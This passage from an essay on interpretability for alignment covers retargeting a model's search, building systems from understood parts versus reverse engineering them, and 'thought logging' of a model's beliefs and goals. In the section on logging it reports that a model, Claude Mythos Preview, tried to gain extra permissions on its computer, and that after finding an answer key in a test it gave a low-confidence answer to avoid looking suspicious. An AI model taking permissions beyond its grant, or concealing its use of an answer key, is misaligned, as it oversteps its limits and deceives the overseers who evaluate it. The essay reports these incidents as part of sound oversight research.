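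Wentworth acknowledges that the plan doesn't seem robust enough for a superintelligence, for which a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He also expects that engineers would have to write the target in terms of the AI's internal concepts instead of finding it ready-made. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* adds that even if the AI has concepts of what we care about, they could be very fuzzy.

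Commenters on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* mostly doubted the assumption about search. Stockfish, a leading chess program, searches through possible moves, but it also relies on specialised methods for judging which moves lead to a win. Those methods would help little if someone changed its goal to having as many pawns as possible at some point in the game. In reply to a similar objection, Wentworth argued that some shortcuts work for many goals. In a maze, for example, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance, which is a useful guide wherever the destination is. He also argued that people can redirect their own search, and gave the example of a man whose work ranged from building a prototype office to finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice.

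These examples show that redirectable search is possible, but not that training produces it. The many local rules in Othello-GPT suggest that a network can play legal moves without containing anything an engineer could redirect. Wentworth would answer that a system without general-purpose search may also be less dangerous.

### Building from known parts or taking apart

People could avoid searching for such parts after training by building systems from parts they already understand. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Reverse Engineering* (2022), the follow-up to his post about cars and elephants, Krueger suggested that the distinction he had been trying to draw was basically the one between engineering and reverse engineering. Deep learning produces advanced systems that people understand poorly, and better reverse engineering would make them easier to understand. People already understand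 the systems produced by what the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls "well-founded AI", but these systems can do less and need better engineering to become more capable. In this simplified picture, both groups are working towards systems that are capable and well understood.

Krueger thinks engineering is better for safety, while reverse engineering is better for competitiveness because developers already have powerful trained networks. He says researchers can work from both ends. He isn't sure which is easier, and suspects that both have the same underlying difficulty. When a commenter objected that a large, well-labelled program can still behave in ways its engineers didn't intend, he answered that people's limited ability to grasp a long explanation is an obstacle for both approaches.

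He also considers an argument for reverse engineering. Recognising a good explanation of a network may be easier than building an equally capable system from understood parts, much as checking a puzzle's solution is easier than solving the puzzle. As he points out, this assumes that people can reliably recognise a good explanation. That assumption looks weaker now that researchers have matched an algorithm perfectly to models with random weights.

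The case for engineering is also incomplete, because a system with known rules can still learn the wrong concepts through reasoning shortcuts. Krueger mentions in a footnote that some people deny that well-founded systems are better understood, and says he doesn't feel equipped to judge this beyond very simple cases. Engineering still has an advantage, because a designer can choose the rules, modules and training examples so that only the intended concepts fit, and can sometimes prove this in advance. Someone studying a finished network can't change how it was trained.

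Some companies are trying to make the engineering route competitive. Guide Labs reports training generative models with billions of parameters that are constrained to explain their outputs in terms of factors people can understand. It has also applied the approach to designing proteins. This constraint determines which named factors an output depends on, but someone still has to check that each factor tracks what its name suggests.

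### Logging beliefs and goals

A complete and correct list of a model's active concepts would not show how they combine into a statement or what attitude the model has towards that statement. Chalmers points out that "kill" and "humans" are active both in a system that represents "kill humans" and in one that represents "don't kill humans". The attitude matters because believing that a war has started is very different from wanting one. He therefore wants interpretability to recover propositional attitudes, which are states such as beliefs, goals and degrees of confidence directed at a complete statement.

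*The Story So Far*, a 2026 overview of interpretability methods, describes Anthropic's study of occasions when its model Claude Mythos Preview took overly aggressive actions, such as trying to gain extra permissions on the computer it was running on. Features for security risks and unsafe code were active at these moments, but blocking them made the model more aggressive. The overview's explanation is that the features had been part of thoughts such as "this is a security risk, so I shouldn't do it".

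Chalmers proposes "thought logging" as a long-term aim, meaning a running record of a system's most important attitudes. For a chess program, the log might include the goal of winning, a judgement with confidence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. He allows for "generalised" attitudes that don't require a mind, so even a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and aim at 70.

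Current methods supply pieces of such a log:

- Causal tracing restores parts of a model's activity after researchers have corrupted its input, to find which parts matter for a fact. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues used it to find where GPT-J stores the location of the Eiffel Tower, and then edited the model to say Rome. The edited model recommended flying to Rome to see the tower, but it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Chalmers takes this as a sign that the method hadn't found a robust representation of the fact.
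- Probes can test a statement if researchers know when it is true. Jiahai Feng and colleagues went further in 2024 by first detecting names and countries and then detecting which of them the model had bound together, for example that Greg lives in Italy.
- Sparse autoencoders can list concepts that nobody chose in advance, but they don't show how the concepts combine into statements.
- A model's written reasoning already consists of statements, but it is often an inaccurate or incomplete record of what the model computes.

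The newer methods that describe activations in sentences come closest to a log. According to *The Story So Far*, one of these methods was in use when Mythos came across an answer key during a test. In the description, the model would give the correct answer with low confidence because high confidence would look suspicious, and the model did so. This single match is modest evidence, though, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found many false claims in descriptions of this general kind.

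World grounding also complicates the log, because the content of a state may depend on the system's surroundings. Chalmers suggests giving the interpreter facts about the environment where they are available. Otherwise the log can replace "water" with a description such as "the clear liquid around here", which usually explains the system's behaviour just as well. For many purposes this seems a sensible way to avoid the dispute over reference.

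*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, draws on the philosophers Willard Van Orman Quine and Donald Davidson to raise a deeper objection. Suppose a system has a belief just when that belief is part of the best interpretation of its behaviour and internal organisation. Several incompatible sets of beliefs and goals may then fit the system equally well, and the log will depend on which set the interpreter chose.

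A simple decision shows how this can happen. An agent takes an umbrella if the probability of rain, multiplied by how bad it would be to get wet, exceeds the cost of carrying the umbrella, which is 1. One log gives the probability as 0.2 and the badness as 10, and another gives 0.4 and 5. Both products are 2, so both logs predict the same choice. Offering the agent a bet on rain could separate them, but only if winning is worth the same in any weather. In general, the choice depends on

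Σ P(s) × U(a, s)

where P(s) is the probability of a situation s and U(a, s) is the value of action a in that situation. An interpreter can multiply the probability of any situation by some factor, divide the values in it by the same factor, and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. The new beliefs and goals then predict every choice as well as the old ones did.

According to the abstract, we must either give up this view of belief or justify stricter constraints on interpretation. Chalmers isn't committed to the view, since he also counts the information a state carries. Access to a network's internals may help too. If one vehicle controls both the umbrella decision and the model's answer to "How likely is rain?", and another controls only how much the model tries to avoid getting wet, researchers have a good reason to prefer one log to the other. But a network might compute only the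 product, and then no experiment could recover a separate belief about rain.
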